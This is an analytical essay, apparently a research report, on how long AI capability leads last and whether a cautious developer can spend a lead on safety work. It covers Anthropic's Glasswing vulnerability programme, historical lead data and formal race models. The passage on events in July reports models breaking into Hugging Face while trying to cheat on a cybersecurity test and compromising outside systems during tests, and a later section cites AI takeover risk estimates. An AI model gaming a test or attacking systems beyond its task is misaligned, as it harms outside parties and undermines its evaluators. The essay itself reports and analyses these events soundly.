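Anthropic's total grew by almost 12,000 in eight weeks, and the number of fixes grew by 15. These figures look bad, and VulnCheck, a security company, calls them "damning", but they are incomplete. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own software, which is where Glasswing was supposed to help most. The ledger is also incomplete for open-source software, since VulnCheck itself had traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, twice the number the ledger listed as fixed.

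The latest figures are better, but still only about one in eight of the flaws has a confirmed patch. At the end of November, Anthropic counted 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and 629 confirmed patches, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Some of the rise since the start of the month may come from better record-keeping.

Checking the findings is a large part of the delay. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had manually reviewed about 6,000. The company said human capacity was its bottleneck. It began letting maintainers request scans and check the results themselves, and sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. This moves the work to volunteers but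 does not reduce it. Of the first 25 reports that curl's maintainers assessed, 19 described no vulnerability and 6 described minor ones. Developers have audited curl unusually heavily, so this result is probably close to the worst case.

The growing number of duplicates also matters for how long a lead lasts. VulnCheck thinks many arise because other people find and fix a flaw while Anthropic's report is pending. If defenders can find the same flaws without Mythos Preview, attackers probably can too.

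VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number could be low for other reasons. Attackers never use most flaws, and if the programme worked, companies would have fixed the dangerous ones in time.

A published fix can help attackers until users install it. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a wave of critical disclosures that month, which strained the specialists who respond to attacks. Lambert sees the strain as a sign that the system is working, since more people and money are going into repairs. The strain also means that many repairs were still unfinished in the seventh month of the head start.

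Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged Glasswing and a second programme into three tiers of access in October. Wider access lets more defenders search for flaws, but defenders were already finding more flaws than anyone could check and repair.

### Protecting others and making the next model safe

Glasswing used a lead to protect other people from a capability that would soon spread. A cautious leader might instead use its lead to make its own next model safe, which would take a different amount of time.

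The lead helps protect others until attackers can freely use a similar model. GPT-5.5 ended this advantage only in part, because OpenAI put strict limits on the public version and gave a less restricted one to vetted defenders. Kimi K3.1 Pro ended it more completely, because anyone can download its parameters. Defenders therefore had close to seven months. The lead gave Anthropic less than four months to delay its own next model, because that time ran out when its closest rival caught up.

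Fixing software flaws also differs from making a more capable model safe. Thousands of engineers at different companies can fix flaws at the same time and test whether each fix works. The fixes remain useful after the lead is gone, and a rival's similar programme adds to the result. Making a model safe is harder to divide up, and it has no equivalent of a patch count to show how much work remains.

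Glasswing also did not require Anthropic to slow its research. The company restricted who could use Mythos Preview but released a stronger model two months later. It gave up some sales, though perhaps not many. The Decoder mentions critics who suspect Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers anyway. The case is good evidence that a leader will delay a release, but weak evidence that it will pause development, which would be a much larger sacrifice.

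Events in July showed the limits of protecting outside software. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The models combined at least three previously unknown flaws. Anthropic then reported that its own models had compromised outside companies' systems during tests, though without using complex flaws. Glasswing helps a little here because better-defended software is harder to break into. But nobody had asked the models to attack these systems, and stopping them from doing so requires changes to the models and to how developers test them.

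## How long leads last across the cases

Leads over the closest rival lasted from two weeks to several years, and the length depends on what counts as the end. The table measures each lead in two ways. Time to parity is the time until a rival first matched the system that set the lead. The next column shows the time until the developer lost first place and did not win it back, which was usually longer because most leaders kept releasing better versions.

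| Lead | What rivals saw | Time to parity | Until passed for good | What sustained or ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Result only | At most 9.5 years | Same | IBM stopped |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | Result and an outline | Over 7.5 months | Unknown | DeepMind published the code |
| IsoDDE, 2026 | Result only | About 5 months on antibodies (nearly level), over 9 on drug binding | Not yet | Private method or data |
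| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Result, limited access | 16 days to 4 months (OpenAI), 7 months (open models) | Unclear | A rich rival was close behind |
| Rybka, 2005–2010 | Program for sale | 17 and 21 months | 4 to 5 years | New versions, until rivals took its ideas |
| Houdini, 2010 | Program for sale | Unknown | About 3 years, apart from a disputed return | Stockfish's testing network |
| Gurobi over CPLEX | Program for sale | 10 to 24 months (estimate) | Unknown | Similar skills and resources |
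| Commercial over open solvers | Program for sale | Almost 7 years so far | Not yet | Many small techniques, private test problems |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Paid access | About 12 months | Not yet, OpenAI regained the lead | Several rich rivals |
| o1, 2024 | Paid access | 4 months | Not yet, OpenAI regained the lead | Rivals already had the ingredients |
| Six leading language models, 2025–26 | Paid access | 2 weeks to 3 months | Not yet | Several rich rivals |
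| Closed American models over Chinese and open ones | Paid access | 3 to 10 months | Not yet | More computing power |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Method | 7 months, in private | Unclear | DeepMind had similar resources |
| AlphaGo, 2016–17 | Method | 6.5 to 11 months, at most 32 for the strongest version | At most 32 months | DeepMind stopped, training got cheaper |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | Method | 14 to 17 months | Soon after parity | DeepMind stopped, volunteers gave computing |
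| AlphaFold, 2018 | Method, in talks | Under 2 years | Not then, AlphaFold 2 followed | DeepMind's next version |
| AlphaFold 3, 2024 | Method | 4 months on small molecules, 2 years on antibodies | Unclear, its developer has a stronger private system | Antibodies were harder |
| COPT's GPU method, 2023 | Method | 26 months | Not yet, COPT regained the lead | NVIDIA's resources |
| SAT Competition winners | Code | At once | Often never, since old winners return | Rivals build on the winner's code |
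| Stockfish, since 2020 | Code | At once | Not yet, after 6 years | Volunteer testing |

When the leader kept its method secret, the strongest rival took between two weeks and about two years to match a given system. That range comes from a dozen leads, nine of them held by language models from the same three companies. Outsiders could not use Deep Blue, AlphaFold 2 or IsoDDE at all, and those leads have no clear end date. When the leader published its method, rivals took between four and 26 months to match the system, or up to 32 if KataGo was the first program to match the strongest AlphaGo Zero. That range comes from seven leads, five of them DeepMind's. When the leader published its code, rivals could match the system the same day. Passing it usually took about a year in the SAT Competition, and nobody has passed Stockfish in six years, but two fields are too few to establish a range.

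The ranges in the table overlap too much to show the expected pattern of leads getting shorter as companies disclose more. The shortest leads belong to companies that disclosed very little. Rivals' resources seem to matter more than disclosure. Gurobi gave all its customers the same closed program, yet its lead over CPLEX amounted to two years at most, while open solvers still haven't matched a commercial program from 2019 after almost seven years. The task matters too, since rivals working from the same AlphaFold 3 paper took six times as long to catch up on antibodies as on small molecules.

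### Which leads get into the record

All the leads in the table come from fields where someone measured performance, which people mostly do where many developers compete. Chess and Go were so popular that volunteers donated computing to help rebuild DeepMind's programs. A lead in an obscure field attracts no such imitators and goes unrecorded. The table therefore probably understates how long technological leads last in general. This bias matters less for frontier AI, which is also a well-known and crowded field.

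The choice of cases can also make leads look too long, because people remember AlphaGo and GPT-4 for being unusually far ahead. No later language model has led for as long as GPT-4 did. But leaving out Stockfish or the commercial solvers because nobody has passed them yet would make leads look too short.

How long a lead appears to last also depends on which follower is measured. scaling01 notes that its forecast for Chinese models follows the two fastest-improving companies, whose risky bets may have paid off. With enough rivals, at least one is likely to look fast by chance. A leader has to worry about whichever rival is fastest, but last year's fastest rival may not keep up its pace.

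In September 2019, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, by analogy with historical cases, that one AI project could gain enough of an advantage to dominate the world even if progress were gradual. For a follow-up, he publicly asked for examples of companies or research projects about three or more years ahead of their nearest competitors, excluding niche technologies that nobody else wanted.

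People suggested Google's search engine and Xerox's research centre in the 1970s and early 1980s, which had much of the personal computer before anyone else, as examples of long leads. One person claimed a lead of more than ten years for software that analyses shapes and maps. None of these examples came with a dated test of when rivals caught up. Another person pointed out that a long lead is hard to tell from a lack of competition. NASA could be called fifty years ahead in crewed flights to the Moon, but for most of that time hardly anyone was trying to catch up. Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that a key argument in his original post had an important flaw, and he offered an improved version.

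A few leads in the table have lasted three years or more. Rybka, Houdini and Stockfish each held first place that long by releasing better versions, and the commercial solvers lead rivals that have far less money. Apart from Deep Blue, whose record is too limited to judge, no single system in the table clearly went three years without a well-funded rival matching it.

### A model of a closing gap

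Leads from better methods should fade differently from leads based on more computing power, and a short calculation shows how. Let one unit of capability be one month of the leader's ordinary progress. The leader advances $a$ units a month, and the follower's own research adds $b$. Spillover and distillation also close a fraction $d$ of the gap $G$ each month, so the gap changes at the rate

$$G'(t) = (a - b) - d\,G(t)$$

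If the leader is faster, the first part widens the gap by the same amount every month. The second part narrows it, and narrows it faster when the gap is wide. The two cancel at a gap of $G^* = (a-b)/d$, and a gap that starts at $G_0$ drifts towards that level:

$$G(t) = G^* + (G_0 - G^*)\,e^{-dt}$$

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses the same equation, with different letters, for two rival countries.

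With the illustrative values $a = 1$, $b = 0.53$ and $d = 0.12$, the gap settles at $0.47/0.12$, or about 3.9 units. The leader covers one unit a month, so this is a calendar lag of 3.9 months, similar to that of the best open-weight models. If the leader then finds a better training method worth four extra units, the gap jumps to 7.9. The extra four units halve every $\ln 2/0.12 = 5.8$ months, so the gap falls to 5.9 units after about six months and 4.9 after a year. The benefit of the new method eventually disappears, but the 3.9-month lag remains because the leader's own research is still faster.

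A leader with more computing power can therefore stay ahead even when ideas leak quickly. If the diffusion rate doubled to 0.24, the lag would fall to 2.0 months. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would have $b = 0.32$ and settle 5.7 months behind.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that a roughly tenfold American advantage in computing has not produced lasting gaps in capability. The model suggests instead that a steady advantage in computing produces a steady lag. China's lag has lasted, never falling below four months from 2023 to 2025 in Epoch AI's data. It is small partly because no one company has all of America's chips. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, points out that what counts is the computing power concentrated in a single project.

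If the leader halts, $a$ drops to zero and the follower draws level after

$$T = \frac{1}{d}\ln\left(1 + \frac{d\,G_0}{b}\right)$$

With the example's figures, $T$ is 5.3 months. That is longer than the calendar lag because the follower has less to copy as it catches up. It gains one unit a month on the day of the halt, 0.53 from its own research and 0.47 from copying, but only 0.53 by the time it draws level.

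A leader can also slow down without stopping. Gan shows that it keeps first place as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which is 0.53 here. At three quarters of its normal speed, the leader would stay ahead, but the gap would shrink towards 1.8 units. The longest it could later stop completely without losing first place would fall from 5.3 months to 2.9.

Nobody has measured $d$ directly. Gan uses 10.6% a month, which comes from fitting the model to an assumed six-month lag and an assumed 12-month catch-up time. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, uses a similar equation for competing economies. Its fastest closing rate is 30% a year, or about 2.5% a month, based on how quickly ordinary research loses its value. With a lag of 3.9 months, a leader that halted would be caught in 4.1 months if the rate were 2.5% a month and in 7.6 months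 if it were 20%.

Some evidence also suggests that followers gain less from the leader than the model assumes. Raman and colleagues compared developers' new models with their previous models and with the best rival model. Developers improved most where their own previous model was weak, but a stronger rival did not predict a bigger improvement. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. If followers catch up mainly because their next gains are easier, a halt by the leader would not slow them much, and the leader could stop for little longer than its calendar lag.

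A follower with plenty of computing power could catch up in less time than its lag. In the fuller version of Gan's model, where computing power keeps growing, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months.

### How well these histories fit frontier AI

Entry costs far more in frontier AI than in the older fields. Volunteers rebuilt AlphaZero, and one developer, with his employer's help, overtook Facebook in Go. Zhang and colleagues note that a frontier language model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. High costs should lengthen leads over followers that lack the money, but not over the few companies that can pay. That fits the language-model record, in which American companies pass one another within weeks while open-weight models trail by months.

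Frontier companies also publish much less than DeepMind did about AlphaGo Zero, but so far this doesn't seem to have protected them for long. DeepSeek matched o1 in four months without a published method, while Facebook took six and a half months to match the weaker version of AlphaGo Zero with one. The comparison is rough, since DeepSeek had already developed part of the method itself. Spillover from other companies' research helps, but it seems too small to make up for having a tenth of the computing power. Epoch AI cites a study in which a company's market value rose by 2 to 3% when other companies working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%.

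Followers can also learn from a language model's answers, much as Leela Zero learned from ELF OpenGo's games. As an example of how much this can help, Epoch AI cites the "mini" models that OpenAI distils from its larger ones. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the smaller models do much worse on some tests. An outside company would probably gain less from distillation because it lacks OpenAI's full access to the larger models.

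Some of these differences would make AI leads last longer than the older ones did, and others would make them shorter. We can't tell from the older cases which effect is stronger. Direct measurements of language models are a better guide, at least while people still do much of the research.

### When AI systems do the research

AI systems already help to build their successors. The research organisation Forethought warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this could widen the capability gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. The gap could grow even if the rival stayed the same number of months behind, because each month would bring more progress.

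According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years it studied as over the two before. Reasoning models have advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. A seven-month lag therefore equals about 8 points at the faster rate and 3.5 at the slower one.

In the gap model, the size of the lead depends heavily on who speeds up. The table uses the same illustrative values as before, with some doubled. It gives the gap in months of progress at the leader's original pace.

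| What speeds up | Gap | Calendar lag | Catch-up time after a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.9 | 3.9 months | 5.3 months |
| Both developers' research | 7.8 | 3.9 months | 5.3 months |
| Both developers' research, and copying | 3.9 | 2.0 months | 2.6 months |
| Only the leader's research | 12.3 | 6.1 months | 11.1 months |

If AI speeds up everyone's research equally, the leader gets further ahead in capability but can't pause for any longer before rivals catch up. If AI also helps followers reconstruct the leader's methods twice as fast, the leader can pause for only half as long. The leader gains time only if AI helps it more than it helps its rivals. That is plausible, since the leader has the best models and more chips to run them on.

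Sytsma considers a stronger version, in which having a lead helps a developer extend it. He starts from an estimate in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that AI software becomes twice as efficient about every six months. He assumes that automated research makes progress four times as fast, that only half of software progress counts towards the lead, and that a quarter of the extra speed remains after rivals copy what they can. The gap then doubles about every 17 months. But the quarter is an assumption, and if rivals copied everything, the gap wouldn't grow this way. Sytsma also finds that a lead can widen without AI improving itself, if the leader learns enough from customers' use to improve its models and better models attract more use.

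Some limits would apply to both sides, including the computing power available for experiments and the months needed to train each new model. Forethought's 2025 analysis, which identifies these two, suggests that better algorithms could ease both limits.

The main counterargument is that followers can skip steps. Suppose a leader uses each model to help build the next. A four-month lead is one generation if each generation takes four months, but four generations if each takes one. In the second case, a follower that can use the leader's newest model for its own research doesn't have to build the three before it, so it saves most of what the leader spent. The leader can prevent this by keeping its best models private or limiting how much each customer can use them. Limits might work well, because running many AI researchers takes a lot of computing and heavy use is easy to notice.

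Limits on customers don't help if a rival steals the model, which would close the gap at once. If the leader's own research stayed faster, the equation implies that it would rebuild about two months of lead in the next six months. But if AI systems did most of the research, the thief would also have the leader's best researchers. The leader could then rebuild its lead only to the extent that it had more chips to run them on or found new methods that the thief could not copy.

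## The strategy of a cautious leader and the lead it needs

Most measured leads in AI last for months. Whether a few months are any use for safety depends on what the leader plans to do with them. The case for a cautious-leader strategy has four premises:

1. Someone will soon build very powerful AI, whatever any one careful developer does.
2. A careful developer that is ahead can slow down at the most dangerous point without losing first place.
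3. Its lead will last long enough for the safety work needed at that point.
4. It will really spend the lead on safety when the time comes.

All four conditions have to hold. If nobody else were going to build the technology, a developer worried about the danger could choose not to build it. If the lead is too short, or the developer keeps it for profit, the strategy only adds another competitor to the race.

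Lawfare, a website on law and national security, quotes Anthropic describing its work as a "calculated bet". The company openly assumes that someone will build powerful AI anyway, and thinks it better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave that position to developers who care less about safety.

### From rival companies to rival countries

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) set out much of the reasoning in a paper about whether AI developers should publish their work. He expected openness to tighten the race, because developers with the same algorithms differ mainly in computing power and data. In a tight race, the leader can't pause without giving up first place. This matters most if some of the safety work has to wait until the system exists. Bostrom imagined a control method that takes six months to design, install and test after the rest of the AI works. A team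 that did this work might lose its lead to a less careful one, and with it its influence over what happened next.

More competitors make the problem worse, because only one of them has to be reckless. If each rival independently has a 10% chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two rivals and 65% with ten.

Bostrom also noted that making a system safe might make it weaker. If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a developer in a close race would lose its lead by using it. A developer far ahead could use the slower AI until someone found a better method. But he thought a big lead had a drawback too, since closer competition makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI.

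OpenAI's 2018 charter offered another way to avoid a race that leaves no time for safety. The company promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Keeping this promise would lengthen the leader's lead by removing a rival, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether another project qualified.

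Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to countries in *Situational Awareness* (2024), where he wrote that "every month of lead will matter for safety too." He expects AI systems to speed up AI research enormously. At some point the United States might have to delay by six months to make sure its systems were safe, or move much of its computing power to safety research. He thinks that with a two-month lead over China it would have no margin for this and would race ahead, but that with a two-year lead it could "cash in" part of the lead. He considers a treaty unrealistic at first, because each side would fear being left behind for good, but thinks that once the United States was clearly winning, it could offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules.

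Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of only months could give a country a decisive military advantage. If China's government believes that too, it has strong reasons to race, steal models or sabotage American data centres, all of which would shorten the lead that the plan needs.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) sets a target of a 12 to 24 month lead for the United States and its allies over Chinese developers. The company thinks they could secure it if governments tighten export controls on chips and disrupt distillation. In May 2026 it described the existing lead as "at least several months". It expects that a neck-and-neck race would push companies in both countries to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. Anthropic competes with these companies and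 would gain commercially from the policies it recommends, so it isn't a neutral source.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to deny advanced chips to authoritarian states. This would give democracies a buffer they could use to build powerful AI more carefully. He doesn't think the buffer could last more than a few years, because those states would eventually make their own chips. Companies in democracies would still compete with each other, so he wants legislation to hold them to common standards.

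Any plan based on a national lead needs legislation, because a national lead doesn't let any one company pause. If China were two years behind but OpenAI and Google were only three months behind, Anthropic would still lose first place by stopping for six months.

### How much safety a lead buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the trade-off between speed and safety. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is $c - s$, so more caution slows a team down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

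A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the second team can match its score only by lowering its own safety to $s - \Delta$. Winning that way is worth $s - \Delta$ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth $(1 - e)s$. The second team stands aside as long as

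$$(1 - e)\,s \ge s - \Delta, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$ or 1, whichever is smaller. Any more caution would tempt the second team to skimp on safety and win.

Armstrong and colleagues don't measure leads in months, but Bostrom's example gives a rough conversion. The table shows the chance of disaster, assuming full safety takes six months of extra work and half the work gives half the safety.

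| Lead | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.75 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 83% | 78% | 67% |
| 3 months | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 6 months | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With enmity at 0.5, a three-month lead lets the leader do all six months of safety work. The second team could overtake by doing only three months of it, but it would then face a 50% chance of disaster, and it does equally well by letting a careful leader finish. So reducing enmity can improve safety as much as lengthening the lead, and the three-month leads common among American companies might be enough if those companies trusted each other.

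The percentages depend on strong assumptions. Half-finished safety work may not reduce the danger at all, or the first month of work may remove most of it. The second team also has to see that the leader is being careful, or it has no reason to stand aside. And the model assumes a race with one finish line, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months.

The model also suggests why leads shrink as more teams compete. If the teams' capabilities are random draws from the same range, the average gap between the best two is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. More teams therefore leave the leader with a smaller lead to give up for safety, even if none of them is unusually capable.

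### When a closer race is safer

In this model, a wider gap always makes the winner safer. But a wide gap can also make the follower desperate. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe study this possibility in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), which models two states that can deploy a technology immediately or wait until they understand its risks.

A simplified version with a single decision shows the logic. Suppose a follower that deploys early wins with probability $p$ and causes a disaster with probability $d$. Otherwise the leader wins. A disaster costs the follower 1 and losing costs it $e$, so standing aside costs $e$ and gambling costs $d + (1 - p - d)e$ on average. Gambling is the better choice when

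$$e > \frac{d}{p + d}$$

If the chance of disaster is 10%, a follower with a 2% chance of winning gambles only when enmity is above 0.83. That threshold falls to 0.5 if the follower has a 10% chance of winning, and to 0.2 if it has a 40% chance.

A follower that is far behind tends to give up, while a hostile one that is fairly close is tempted to gamble by deploying a system it barely understands. If the hostile follower catches up, the shared risk falls because it can compete without taking that gamble. Between less hostile rivals, catching up raises the risk, because the follower waits while it is behind and deploys once it draws level.

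For a cautious leader, a middling lead over a hostile rival could therefore be more dangerous than no lead. A longer lead helps when it is long enough to make the rival give up, or when the rival isn't desperate. This strengthens the case for reducing enmity, which lowers the risk in both models.

Stafford and his co-authors also find that safety research can backfire. If states are holding back a technology because it is too dangerous, making it somewhat safer may persuade them to deploy it. A leader that uses its lead to develop partial safety methods and then publishes them could run into this problem.

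### What developers know about their rivals

A leader has to decide how long to pause without knowing exactly how far ahead it is. Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases, in which teams know no team's capability, only their own, or every team's. The table gives the risk of disaster calculated from their formulas. The range is the spread of possible capabilities, so a larger range means skill matters more and cutting corners on safety matters less.

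| Teams | Enmity | Range | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

It is always safest for teams to know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead gains little by taking risks. It is less clear which of the other two cases is safer. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only when all the teams are weak. When every team knows every team's capability, two strong teams will also cut corners if they are nearly level.

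Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model, so that the team with the best score doesn't always win. If $k_i$ is a state's capability minus its safety, its chance of beating state $j$ is

$$\frac{e^{m k_i}}{e^{m k_i} + e^{m k_j}}$$

Here $e$ is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and $m$ measures how decisive a small advantage is. A state that is ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time when $m$ is 1, 77% when $m$ is 6 and 98% when $m$ is 20.

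When enmity is high, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only if the race is decisive (above about $m = 6$ in their main example). When luck matters more, cutting corners gains little, so learning that a rival is close does less harm. Learning that a rival is far behind still lets both sides relax.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical cases. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Soviet leaders encouraged the belief by boasting. The United States responded by building quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear weapons secret and prompted no race. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it. Still, the missile case shows a danger for a cautious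 leader, which may refuse to pause because it thinks its rivals are closer than they are.

AI companies can see each other's released models on public leaderboards, but not their private ones. A leader that estimates its lead at three months, but could be wrong by two months either way, can safely pause for only one month.

The race is also probably quite decisive by Emery-Xu and colleagues' standard. They expect decisiveness to be high when researchers can predict what more effort will achieve, and language model developers can predict the results of larger training runs fairly well. If the race is decisive, leaderboards that show rivals level with each other may be making it more dangerous.

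Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's caution counts too, each state gets less of the benefit of its own safety work and does less of it. When states don't know their own capabilities, enmity is 0.9 and the loser's choices count for half, each state chooses only 55% as much safety as it would if only the winner's caution counted. This version is closer to the situation in AI, where models from several companies broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. A careful leader can't make up for careless followers if any of them can do serious damage.

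### How much lead is enough

We can't use the models to work out how many months a leader needs, because nobody knows how long the necessary safety work would take. The published figures are judgements. Bostrom's six months was only an example. Aschenbrenner also mentions a six-month delay, and he treats a two-month lead as no margin at all and a two-year lead as healthy. Anthropic's goal of 12 to 24 months is a judgement about what policy could achieve, not an estimate of how long safety work would take.

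An AI safety researcher who commented on Amodei's January essay put the chance of an AI takeover at around 20% in a scenario meant to be optimistic for Anthropic, in which the company has a three-month lead. The researcher thought a lead of two or three years, spent well on safety, would lower the risk substantially but was unlikely, and put the overall chance of a takeover at about 40%. These numbers are personal guesses, based mainly on the view that current methods probably wouldn't control systems far more capable than people, and that such systems might arrive soon after AI automates AI research.

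Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is more optimistic and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. This disagreement matters more than any difference over how long leads last, because a short lead or none is enough if safety takes only ordinary care, while even two years might be too short if it requires new science.

Measured leads fall short of nearly all these figures. American rivals have recently passed each new leader within about three months, so a company that paused for six months would lose first place by the halfway point. If the American companies all paused together, their longer lead over Chinese and open-weight developers might be just enough for six months of work. Anthropic's goal would require the average Chinese lag of seven months to double or triple. Catching up after a full stop might take a little longer than these lags, but probably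 not by enough to change the comparison.

A leader could also slow down by moving computing power from capabilities to safety. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. In principle, American developers could match China's computing power on capabilities and use the other ten elevenths of their own for safety research without giving up their lead.

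The plan would need American companies to act together, since none of them has an elevenfold advantage over its closest American rival. It might also gain less time than it seems to. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, cutting computing power to an eleventh would make a month's progress take a little over three months. That helps a lot in ordinary times, but not if AI systems are making several years of progress in a few months. The plan also depends on good security, because a rival that stole the leading model would get the benefit of the extra computing power without having it.

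### Do leads last long enough to matter?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri criticises the "durable lead assumption", the belief that a country can turn a burst of speed into a lasting technological gap. Supporters point to the cost of data centres, export controls on chips and the difficulty of switching systems. Abiri replies that the gap has narrowed anyway. On a leaderboard based on users' votes, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 to 0.3 percentage points during 2024. He adds that people carry ideas between countries, and that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had been undergraduates at Chinese universities.

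This evidence probably overstates how fast leads disappear. Gaps in percentage points shrink as scores near a test's maximum, even if the gap in months doesn't. The figures also end in early 2025, when the lag between open and closed models was at its shortest. Anthropic expects the American lead to grow, because more computing power also helps a developer find better algorithms. So far Chinese developers have neither caught up nor fallen far behind, which doesn't clearly support either view.

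Abiri's argument is mainly about deregulation. He objects to giving up safety rules to gain speed, whereas a cautious leader wants speed so that it has time for safety work. But the objection still applies to a developer that neglects safety early on to get ahead. It would be accepting a definite loss of safety in return for a lead of a few months that it might never have.

Abiri concedes that even a year's lead could be worth a sacrifice if it brought a decisive benefit, such as the chance to secure critical infrastructure. Project Glasswing used a lead for a similar purpose, though most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic counted still had no confirmed patch when open models caught up.

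### Does seeking the lead speed up the race?

A developer that tries to stay ahead gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, leads other companies to race too. Amodei partly agrees, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field." The quick imitation of AlphaFold 2 and o1 also suggests that rivals learn where to invest from a leader's results.

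The usual reply is that time near the end of development is worth more than time now. Suppose that competing hard brings powerful AI forward by six months and gives the leader a three-month pause. The trade makes sense only if a month of safety work during the pause is worth more than two months of it today. Bostrom argues that some safety work depends on the details of the finished system, which is a good reason to think this might be true. Researchers would also have much better AI systems to help them by then. On the other hand, it takes years to pass laws, train people and reach international agreements, and the six months lost to an earlier arrival can't be recovered.

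Nobody has measured how much one company speeds up the field. The effect is probably small while several rich companies are racing anyway, and larger for a company that makes a breakthrough the others weren't expecting. But every company can excuse itself by saying its own effect is small, and if they all do, the race goes faster than any of them wanted.

### Will a leader really spend its lead?

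In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader spends its whole lead on safety, because a disaster would hurt it too and it knows the exact risk. A real company doesn't know the risk and has commercial reasons to underestimate it. Its managers might always conclude that the critical point is still one model away.

Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He also says it would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that outside pressure has forced some of its choices. The slowdowns that companies announced later in 2026 are a better test than Project Glasswing, which delayed a release but not research.

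Outsiders can't easily verify a leader's promise to use its lead to be careful, which weakens the strategy even if the leader is sincere. In the race model, the second team holds back because it can see that the leader is being careful. A rival that doubts the leader's caution has less reason to hold back. Independent evaluators inside companies could help if rivals trust their reports.

### Setting an example without being first

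Amodei uses the phrase "race to the top" to mean showing that responsible practices are possible and putting pressure on other companies to adopt them. He says critics misunderstand it as building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. For example, he asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Anthropic can also publish safety methods for others to use.

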